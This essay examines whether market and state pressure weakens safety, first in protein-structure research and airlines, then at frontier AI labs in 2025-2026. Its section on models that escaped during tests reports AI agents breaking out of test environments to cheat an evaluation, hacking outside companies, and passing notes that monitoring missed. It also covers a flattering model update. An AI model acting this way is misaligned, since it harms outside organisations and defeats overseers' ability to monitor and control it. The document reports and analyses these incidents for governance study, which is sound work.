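Scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins compete for the credit of publishing a discovery first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this competition using the Protein Data Bank, an international archive in which every structure is scored on how well it fits the experimental data. They measured the quality of research rather than safety, but the competition they studied is unusually close to a pure race.

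Hill and Stein used what researchers knew about each protein in advance to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Scientists working on the higher-ranked proteins were 60 percent more likely to be racing another team. These scientists also finished more than two months sooner, and the quality of their structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure from the 50th percentile to about the 24th.

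Hill and Stein also tested whether promising proteins might simply be harder to work out. They looked at groups that the US government funds to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20 percent of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists' structures. The quality of their work declined less on promising proteins than other scientists' work did, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In a separate survey experiment, scientists from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if they believed a project was very competitive.

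Quality suffered even though other scientists could look up the scores, so making a problem visible doesn't necessarily prevent it. Credit depends heavily on who finishes first, and no regulator holds back a structure until the team has done the work properly. The prize doesn't have to be enormous to have this effect, since teams that lost a race received only 21 percent fewer citations, according to Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025).

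Other researchers later repeated the work and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repetition has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Rushed missile tests may be harder to correct in this way, because an accident may kill the people who would have improved the missile.

### Airlines short of money

A 1990 study by the economist Nancy Rose found that more profitable American airlines tended to have fewer accidents afterwards, and that the link was stronger for smaller airlines. An airline that is short of money may postpone maintenance or spend less on training. Passengers won't notice until something goes wrong, and although regulators can ground a dangerous airline, they can't watch every repair.

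Poor management could cause both low profits and accidents, so the link between them may not be causal. Rose also measured financial health rather than competition, and an airline can lose money for other reasons, such as expensive fuel. The accident rate kept falling after Congress let airlines compete on fares in 1978.

Other airline studies disagree about the link between profits and safety. Devra Golbe found no significant relationship in 1986. In 2013 Peter Madsen found that accidents and less serious incidents were most likely at airlines close to their profit targets, rather than at the poorest ones. Managers who can just reach a target by skimping on safety may be more tempted to do so than managers who will miss it anyway. Madsen's result, unlike Rose's, does not fit the race models in which a desperate laggard takes the most risk.

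### Public owners, private owners and priority races

| Setting | Did customers want safety? | Could they see it? | Could a regulator punish neglect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals | Not much, because the pollution mostly affected other people | Rarely | Yes, but it fined public owners less often |
| Water utilities | Yes | Mostly through reports from the utility itself | Yes, but it could hardly close a city's water supply |
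| Nuclear plants | Yes, but they couldn't choose their plant | No | Yes, by shutting the plant |
| Emissions inspections | No, most wanted to pass | They could see which garages were lenient | Yes, but cheating was hard to catch |
| Protein structures | Yes, other scientists wanted accurate structures | Yes, in published scores | There was no regulator |
| Airlines | Yes | Usually only after an accident | Yes, by grounding the airline |

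Profit made nuclear companies more careful, or at least no less careful, because they lost money when a reactor broke down. It made garages less honest because they lost money by doing their job properly. Competition between private owners therefore seems most dangerous when customers benefit from a company's neglect and other people suffer the harm. When customers want safety but can't see it, as on an airline, more depends on the regulator and on whether the company can afford precautions.

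Public ownership also had mixed effects. Public utilities broke more rules than private ones, but public employees were sometimes more careful. Barahona and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Thomas Hubbard in which California's state inspectors failed more than twice as many cars as private garages did. Those inspectors had no customers to lose, and the federally funded protein groups had less reason to hurry. Public bodies seem to do well when safety or accuracy is their main job, and worse when it competes with another goal and nobody can easily punish them.

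None of these studies covers a military programme directly, but a weapons programme in a close race would combine several of the conditions that led to neglect. It would be government-owned, and so hard for other agencies to punish, and much of its reward would come from finishing first. Outsiders can look up the quality of a protein structure, but secrecy would hide a weapons programme's mistakes from them.

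This suggests that such a programme would be less careful than a company under a strict regulator, but late water samples and poor-quality protein structures are very different from nuclear weapons. The record of the US naval reactor programme also shows that a military organisation can police itself well.

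## Market pressure on frontier AI labs

Users can judge a chatbot's answers, but they can't see whether its developer could contain a more dangerous model that it is still testing. The labs will also have to earn back the cost of scaling AI, which Goldman Sachs estimates at more than $7 trillion over the next five years (cited in Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in late September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. Anthropic has since gone public. A lab that falls behind can lose customers to other labs or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run.

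### Promises that depend on rivals

Labs publish safety frameworks, which set rules for testing models and for holding them back. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), if a model reaches the "High" capability threshold, for example by being able to give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, OpenAI will not deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. The people who want to launch a model can therefore also decide that it is safe enough, which the Navy's SUBSAFE programme does not allow.

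The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's framework already contained a similar exception.

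The argument for this clause is that a safeguard protects few people if criminals can get the same help from another company's model. That makes sense for deliberate misuse, but not for accidents. If two labs each have a model they can't control, the second model adds its own chance of escaping. The clause could also let the most careless lab lower everyone else's standards, because each of the others would need to be only slightly more careful. The clause shows what OpenAI is willing to consider, but so far the company has not dropped a precaution under it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company required stronger safeguards for Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity.

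Anthropic went further in February 2026 by narrowing its commitment to pause training. Its original policy, from 2023, required a pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under the new policy, quoted by Axios, Anthropic promises to delay development when necessary "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so it no longer has to stop if it believes it is level with its rivals or behind them.

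Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It added that it could not tell clearly from tests whether models had crossed its thresholds, and that some of the strongest protections would need government help. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

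This is close to conclusive evidence that market pressure can weaken safety commitments, because Anthropic said at the time that it was weakening one in response to its competitors. The new rule also resembles the basic race model, in which a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. But Anthropic gave other reasons too, and it relaxed a promise about the future rather than skipping a particular test.

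Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of OpenAI's reported valuation. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers the models it has released but covers models used inside the company only "in some cases".

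### Shorter tests

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. According to *The Washington Post*, in May 2024 it compressed testing of the model's successor, GPT-4o, into about a week and invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. It announced GPT-4o a day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

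The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some testers of OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week to test it. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report.

OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation may have sped up routine checks, but finding an unexpected danger still takes time. The GPT-4o launch is the best evidence that competition shortened the tests, because the date was so close to a rival's event. More recently, OpenAI took longer to assess at least one danger. It concluded on August 7, 2026, that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and gathered evidence until September 1 before confirming the rating.

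### Flattery and the suicide lawsuits

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. The model praised terrible business ideas and encouraged a user who said they had stopped taking medication. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

Within about a week, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. It had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another training signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and the company had no specific test for flattery, so it launched the update.

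The market corrected this problem quickly, but it had also helped cause it, because customers had rated flattering answers highly. As with social media, people can enjoy a feature that is bad for them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users demanded the old model back. The company restored it for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

Other users suffered much greater harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

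In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. They say that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. It says that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. As of early 2026, no court had decided whether ChatGPT had caused a death.

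The Raine lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI brought forward GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and cut months of planned safety tests to a week. If internal messages confirm this, the case will be among the clearest examples of a market race weakening safety. Even so, longer tests might not have saved Raine. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and tests built around short exchanges could have missed that problem no matter how many weeks they ran.

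Nobody knows how often chatbots contribute to suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have had such thoughts anyway, and a chatbot may have helped some.

The lawsuits seem to have led the companies to take precautions sooner. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued, and its *Safety* news page lists new protections for teenagers in October 2026. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, 13 months after Garcia's lawsuit.

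### Models that escaped during tests

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand, and the company's monitoring failed to flag this. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. By late September Anthropic had reported four such cases, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

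Both labs had run these models without some of the safeguards they use on public versions, partly for a sensible reason. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company reduced safeguards to test the models' hacking abilities fully, since testers learn little about what a model can do if it refuses to hack. But such a test requires better isolation and closer monitoring than usual. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

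According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on September 29 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If so, the executives neglected a known hazard. Attributing this to competition would also require evidence that they were worried about falling behind, rather than simply unconvinced by the warnings.

| Measure | Flattering update | Chatbots and suicide | Escapes during tests |
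|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure | Unknown, though hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT | Unknown, because nobody can count the deaths that chatbots caused or prevented | Unknown, because outsiders don't know how many such tests the labs run |
| Fix lag | About three days from launch | At least five weeks at OpenAI and 13 months at Character.AI, counting from the first lawsuit against each | Months from the reported warnings at OpenAI, whose models escaped again in September |
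| Who bore the harm | Users | Users and their families | Other organisations and their users |
| Disclosure | OpenAI explained the error within about a week | Mostly through lawsuits | Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI said its models were responsible |
| What ended the neglect | Users' complaints | Lawsuits and news reports led to some precautions | A victim's disclosure led to new safeguards, but they did not end the problem |

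### What the pauses cost

OpenAI slowed down in response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for the latest models it planned to release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It said that stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

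Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI presented these measures as part of a broader tightening of standards. Anthropic responded that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than a month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed Claude's break-ins. Labs evidently compete for a reputation for safety, but that reputation isn't always good evidence that a lab is safe.

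The August measures were not enough, and OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), relays a TechCrunch report that, before this pause, an agent had exploited a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to reach public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images. Other incidents before the pause involved unauthorised access to government websites.

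OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes stricter rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI has also begun to adopt safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

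OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but it has not published a figure for the damage. The company kept selling during the pause, which was still in force on September 29 when it unveiled a range of products, including a new personal assistant. News of its plan to raise money at a $1.4 trillion valuation came the same day, which suggests it did not expect the pause to deter investors. Sam Altman, its chief executive, postponed the company's stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". That may have reduced OpenAI's flexibility, but it could still raise money privately.

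Anthropic's delay was longer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

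Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay, and its February policy would have let it continue if it had no significant lead. The delay is the best evidence against the view that labs always sacrifice safety to stay ahead. But Anthropic promotes itself as the careful lab, so caution may also help it attract customers and staff. Outsiders can't tell how much sooner the model would have been ready without the delay.

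These decisions fit the basic race model less well than Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms slow down when the danger is great enough. OpenAI's leaders became much more cautious after seeing their own models break into another company. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and Axios observed in August that neither lab was stopping.

### The White House Accord

Labs have also asked for rules that would slow everyone at once. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated.

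On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that the others use. Mascellino lists four layers of protection that companies should set up:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
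- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not slow the race in Gan's model.

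Signing required almost nothing of the companies. Good auditing would be more demanding, though OpenAI was already moving toward it. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication of the results.

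As with New York's emissions tests, a lab that chooses its own evaluator may prefer one that seldom finds serious problems, and evaluators who want more work may oblige. Mills reports concerns about evaluators' close ties to the industry and their shared funders and investors. The accord's auditors would report to a committee of the company's own board, and they would have less power than SUBSAFE's safety office, which can stop a submarine's certification.

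Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had earlier blamed the companies for the race. He told Axios that they had stalled meaningful regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

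Some labs now want stronger common rules. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would need safeguards before each increase in capability. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that shared standards would keep careful companies from being at a disadvantage. They did not explain how anyone would enforce the limits.

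If labs agreed to a common limit, they would need a shared way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He also publishes OpenAI's figures, which help competitors see where it stands. It is unusual for a company to give up secrecy like this for the sake of coordination. But the figures come from OpenAI's private code, so outsiders can't verify them, and Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs.

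### Visible harm and rare catastrophes

Competition could push frontier AI labs to prevent some kinds of accidents more than others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, distinguishes product accidents, which hurt a company's customers, from accidents that hurt other people. Customers who learn that a product is dangerous can buy something else, which gives the company a reason beyond the threat of lawsuits to prevent product accidents. People who aren't customers can't respond this way, so Trout expects market pressure to do least to prevent catastrophes that mainly hurt people outside the company and its customers.

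A catastrophe can also cost more than a company is worth. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would do $5 trillion of damage. The precaution saves the world $5 billion on average. But shareholders of a company worth $1.4 trillion can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves them at most $1.4 billion on average, which is less than it costs. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can't make it pay for all the harm it causes.

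Competition makes this worse, according to Trout. A lab that spends heavily on safety research pays the whole cost, while its rivals can use the results. One lab's disaster would also damage the whole industry's reputation, so each lab bears only part of the loss from its own carelessness. Founders of young companies may be overconfident too. Trout would require labs to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that checks their precautions. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in this remedy, but Trout's account of the problem doesn't depend on insurance.

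The flattering update and the escapes fit the argument fairly well. OpenAI took no more than three days to withdraw a model that annoyed its customers, but it reportedly disregarded warnings about its internal systems for months. It made expensive changes to its research only after an outside company noticed the attack. The hazard was visible by then, so the August pause doesn't show that a lab will spend as much on dangers that have not yet embarrassed it. Anthropic's six-week delay is the main exception, because it concerned risks inside the lab and, according to Amodei, did not follow an incident.

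However, the argument is too optimistic about harm to customers. Many people liked GPT-4o's flattery, and a teenager who becomes attached to a chatbot is unlikely to switch to a safer one. The market rewards safety that customers notice and want, and they don't notice or want protection from some dangers to themselves. In those cases, lawsuits seem to have done more to improve safety than competition has.

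Keeping the strongest models inside the labs could make the problem worse. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also fear executives will choose profits over safety. Most of the sources are anonymous, but the report is consistent with what both companies have admitted about their models.

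A lab that holds back a working model loses the revenue from selling it. But the lab could still use the model for its own research, perhaps to build the next one faster, and customers and outside researchers would have no chance to find its faults. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company's new safety requirements could slow releases.

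### Independent ratings

Safety ratings might push AI companies to compete on safety, as crash-test ratings did with carmakers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent. Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would accept or said which capabilities would make them pause development.

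The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 grades eight companies on their behaviour as well as their written rules. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got more than a D for existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI that is smarter than people. The leading labs did better on harms that AI already causes.

The argument about visible harm predicts this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, so even a lab that tried hard might get a poor grade. The institute also campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and its reviewers may weigh catastrophic risks more heavily than others would.

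Both assessments came before the escapes and pauses of 2026. OpenAI might now get a better grade for its precautions because of its new monitoring, but a worse one for its record because of the incidents that led to it. Anthropic's February change would probably lower its score on any criterion that rewards a firm commitment to pause, even though it later delayed a model voluntarily.

AI ratings also lack some of the advantages of crash tests. A testing organisation can buy a car and crash it without the manufacturer's permission, but an evaluator can't find out how a lab monitors an unreleased model unless the lab gives it access.

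## State pressure on frontier AI labs

A government can insist on access to a lab's unreleased model, which an independent evaluator has to ask for. It can also buy the lab's models, stop the lab from selling them, or take the lab over. Officials who believe they are in a military race may use these powers to hurry labs rather than to make them careful.

### Is there a military AI race?

Military AI did not meet the strict test of an arms race in 2020, which is abnormal growth in defence spending. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites an estimate that the US Department of Defense spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of its budget. Doubling that amount the next year would have increased the department's total spending by only about 0.7 percent.

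The figures have since risen. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a category that includes drones and robotic boats. The total national defence request was about $1 trillion, roughly 13 percent more than the year before. After inflation, that increase is close to Wallace's threshold of 10 percent. But most of it was not for AI, and Wallace's definition requires at least two countries to raise spending this fast. China announced a 7.2 percent increase in its defence budget for 2025, though it may spend more than it announces.

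Most scholars also reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars in this literature tend to agree that a general-purpose technology cannot be the object of an arms race as a missile can, but some accept that countries could have an arms race in military uses of AI. That distinction is hard to maintain at a frontier lab, which may sell versions of the same model to an office worker and an intelligence analyst.

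Some military programmes are clearly responses to a rival. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. It said the plan was meant to counter China's larger forces. By the deadline it had reportedly fielded hundreds.

American officials talk about a race more openly than Chinese ones. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. China's armed forces say they are preparing for "intelligentised" warfare, but the country's main AI plan, from August 2025, is about spreading the technology through industry, science and public services. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants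 to reach superintelligence first. They also see less secrecy and looser controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race.

Public statements can't rule out a secret Chinese programme. But American officials' beliefs affect safety more than whether the race is real, as they did in the late 1950s, when experts overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. In his memo, Hegseth tells staff to accept a safety risk for the sake of speed, which is close to conclusive evidence that such beliefs affect safety.

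### The Pentagon as a customer

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over the wording of a contract. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude's use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

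The company said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. It objected to surveillance because, it argued, AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Only the first objection is about whether the technology works safely. The surveillance objection would apply even to a model that worked perfectly, because it concerns what a government might do with it.

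On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders. He called their concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for companies that might expose the government to spying or sabotage, which is hard to reconcile with the second threat's premise that the company is essential to national security.

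After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Sided with Anthropic at a preliminary stage |
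| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case |
| August 27 | District court | Struck down one designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors |
| September 25 | Appeals court | Upheld the other designation by 2 to 1 |

The first two decisions came before either court had heard the full case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* describes the appeals judges as far more sympathetic to the government. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against interference with military purchasing during a war.

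The judges also disagreed about safety. The appeals court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on. Designers of nuclear weapons faced the same conflict between making sure a weapon always works when ordered and making sure it never works otherwise.

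Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, found little evidence that Anthropic posed this danger. Once the Pentagon has installed Claude, the company cannot access it or see how it is used, and can enforce its two restrictions only through a contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A model's training can still make it refuse a request. This happened in 2025 when a public health agency used Claude's ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them.

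On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear its case against the Department of War, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

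### OpenAI's contract

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI also set limits. It runs the models only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and keeps its own safety systems in place. It says these arrangements will let it check independently how the Pentagon uses the models.

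MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* lists three uses that OpenAI says it forbids: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and objected to Anthropic's designation. Axios reports that critics thought the agreement still allowed a broad range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans.

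OpenAI's technical checks could in practice restrict the Pentagon more than Anthropic's contract did, because Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was keeping its promise. But the checks work only if OpenAI is willing to act on them, and what happened to Anthropic may discourage a lab from cutting off the Pentagon.

Competition between labs helped the Pentagon, because Hegseth could reject Anthropic's terms and turn to other suppliers. A lab that refuses a contract on safety grounds can expect a rival to take it. The refusal helped Anthropic with consumers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days that followed. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which new subscriptions may not have replaced.

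The Pentagon pushed labs to deploy models with fewer restrictions, but there is no sign that it made them train new models faster. It is not clear that the military race was the reason for this pressure. Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" in the same January memo in which he urged speed, which suggests that it was, but a military with no rival might also dislike a supplier that sets conditions. Anthropic's lawsuit made public the emails and deadlines that it and the Pentagon had exchanged, much as lawsuits exposed Ford's crash tests, but how the armed forces use the models is still secret.

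### Early access to models

The clearest case in which fear of China weakened a safety measure is the order on testing frontier models. By spring 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". In May, according to Just Security, Trump withdrew a draft order hours before its signing ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their competition with China.

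Trump signed a weaker version of the order on June 2. Under it, security agencies build a classified benchmark, or standard test, of AI models' hacking abilities. Developers can ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify for review, and can then give the government access up to 30 days before release, down from a reported 90 days in the earlier draft. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, but argues that the benchmark could support a mandatory system later.

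Giving the government early access to a model doesn't necessarily slow its developer down. If the lab would have spent those 30 days on its own tests, the government can test at the same time. The lab can also keep training its next model. A longer review is more likely to delay a release, but it leaves more time to find dangers that don't show up in the first few weeks.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

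On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. It did so using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Fable 5. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

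Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the government apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. That would be a reasonable safety concern, but the government had published no threshold for what made a model too dangerous, and it acted after customers had begun to rely on the models. It was also fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether it wanted to fix a hazard or punish a company it disliked.

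The legal basis for the withdrawal was also uncertain. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, export rules are an awkward fit for it. One rule might have covered model weights more directly, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

The withdrawal was the most forceful way the American government slowed a frontier lab in 2026. It interrupted the use of finished models, but there is no public evidence that it delayed the training of new ones. It also shows that a government that believes it is in a race will sometimes hold back its own side's best technology. Officials may have thought that a model that foreigners could misuse was a bigger threat than a short delay.

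### A testing framework that nobody can read

The government has hidden much of what it does with its new powers. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised the framework for testing models in early August but declined to publish it. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* notes that the government had shaped the release terms of two of the most powerful models within weeks of the June order.

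The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because developers could train their models to do well on published questions and criminals could learn which kinds of attack it considers most dangerous. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure. The government could say who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal without revealing any questions. The FDA publishes what it expects of a new drug, whereas a lab with a new model may have to guess what officials will accept, and most of its staff lack the security clearances they would need to find out.

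Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the tests improve safety. If the government clears a model that later helps someone hack a hospital, the public may never learn whether testers missed the danger or officials overruled them. People living near the American nuclear weapons factories had a similar problem, although no comparable harm has yet come to light with AI.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

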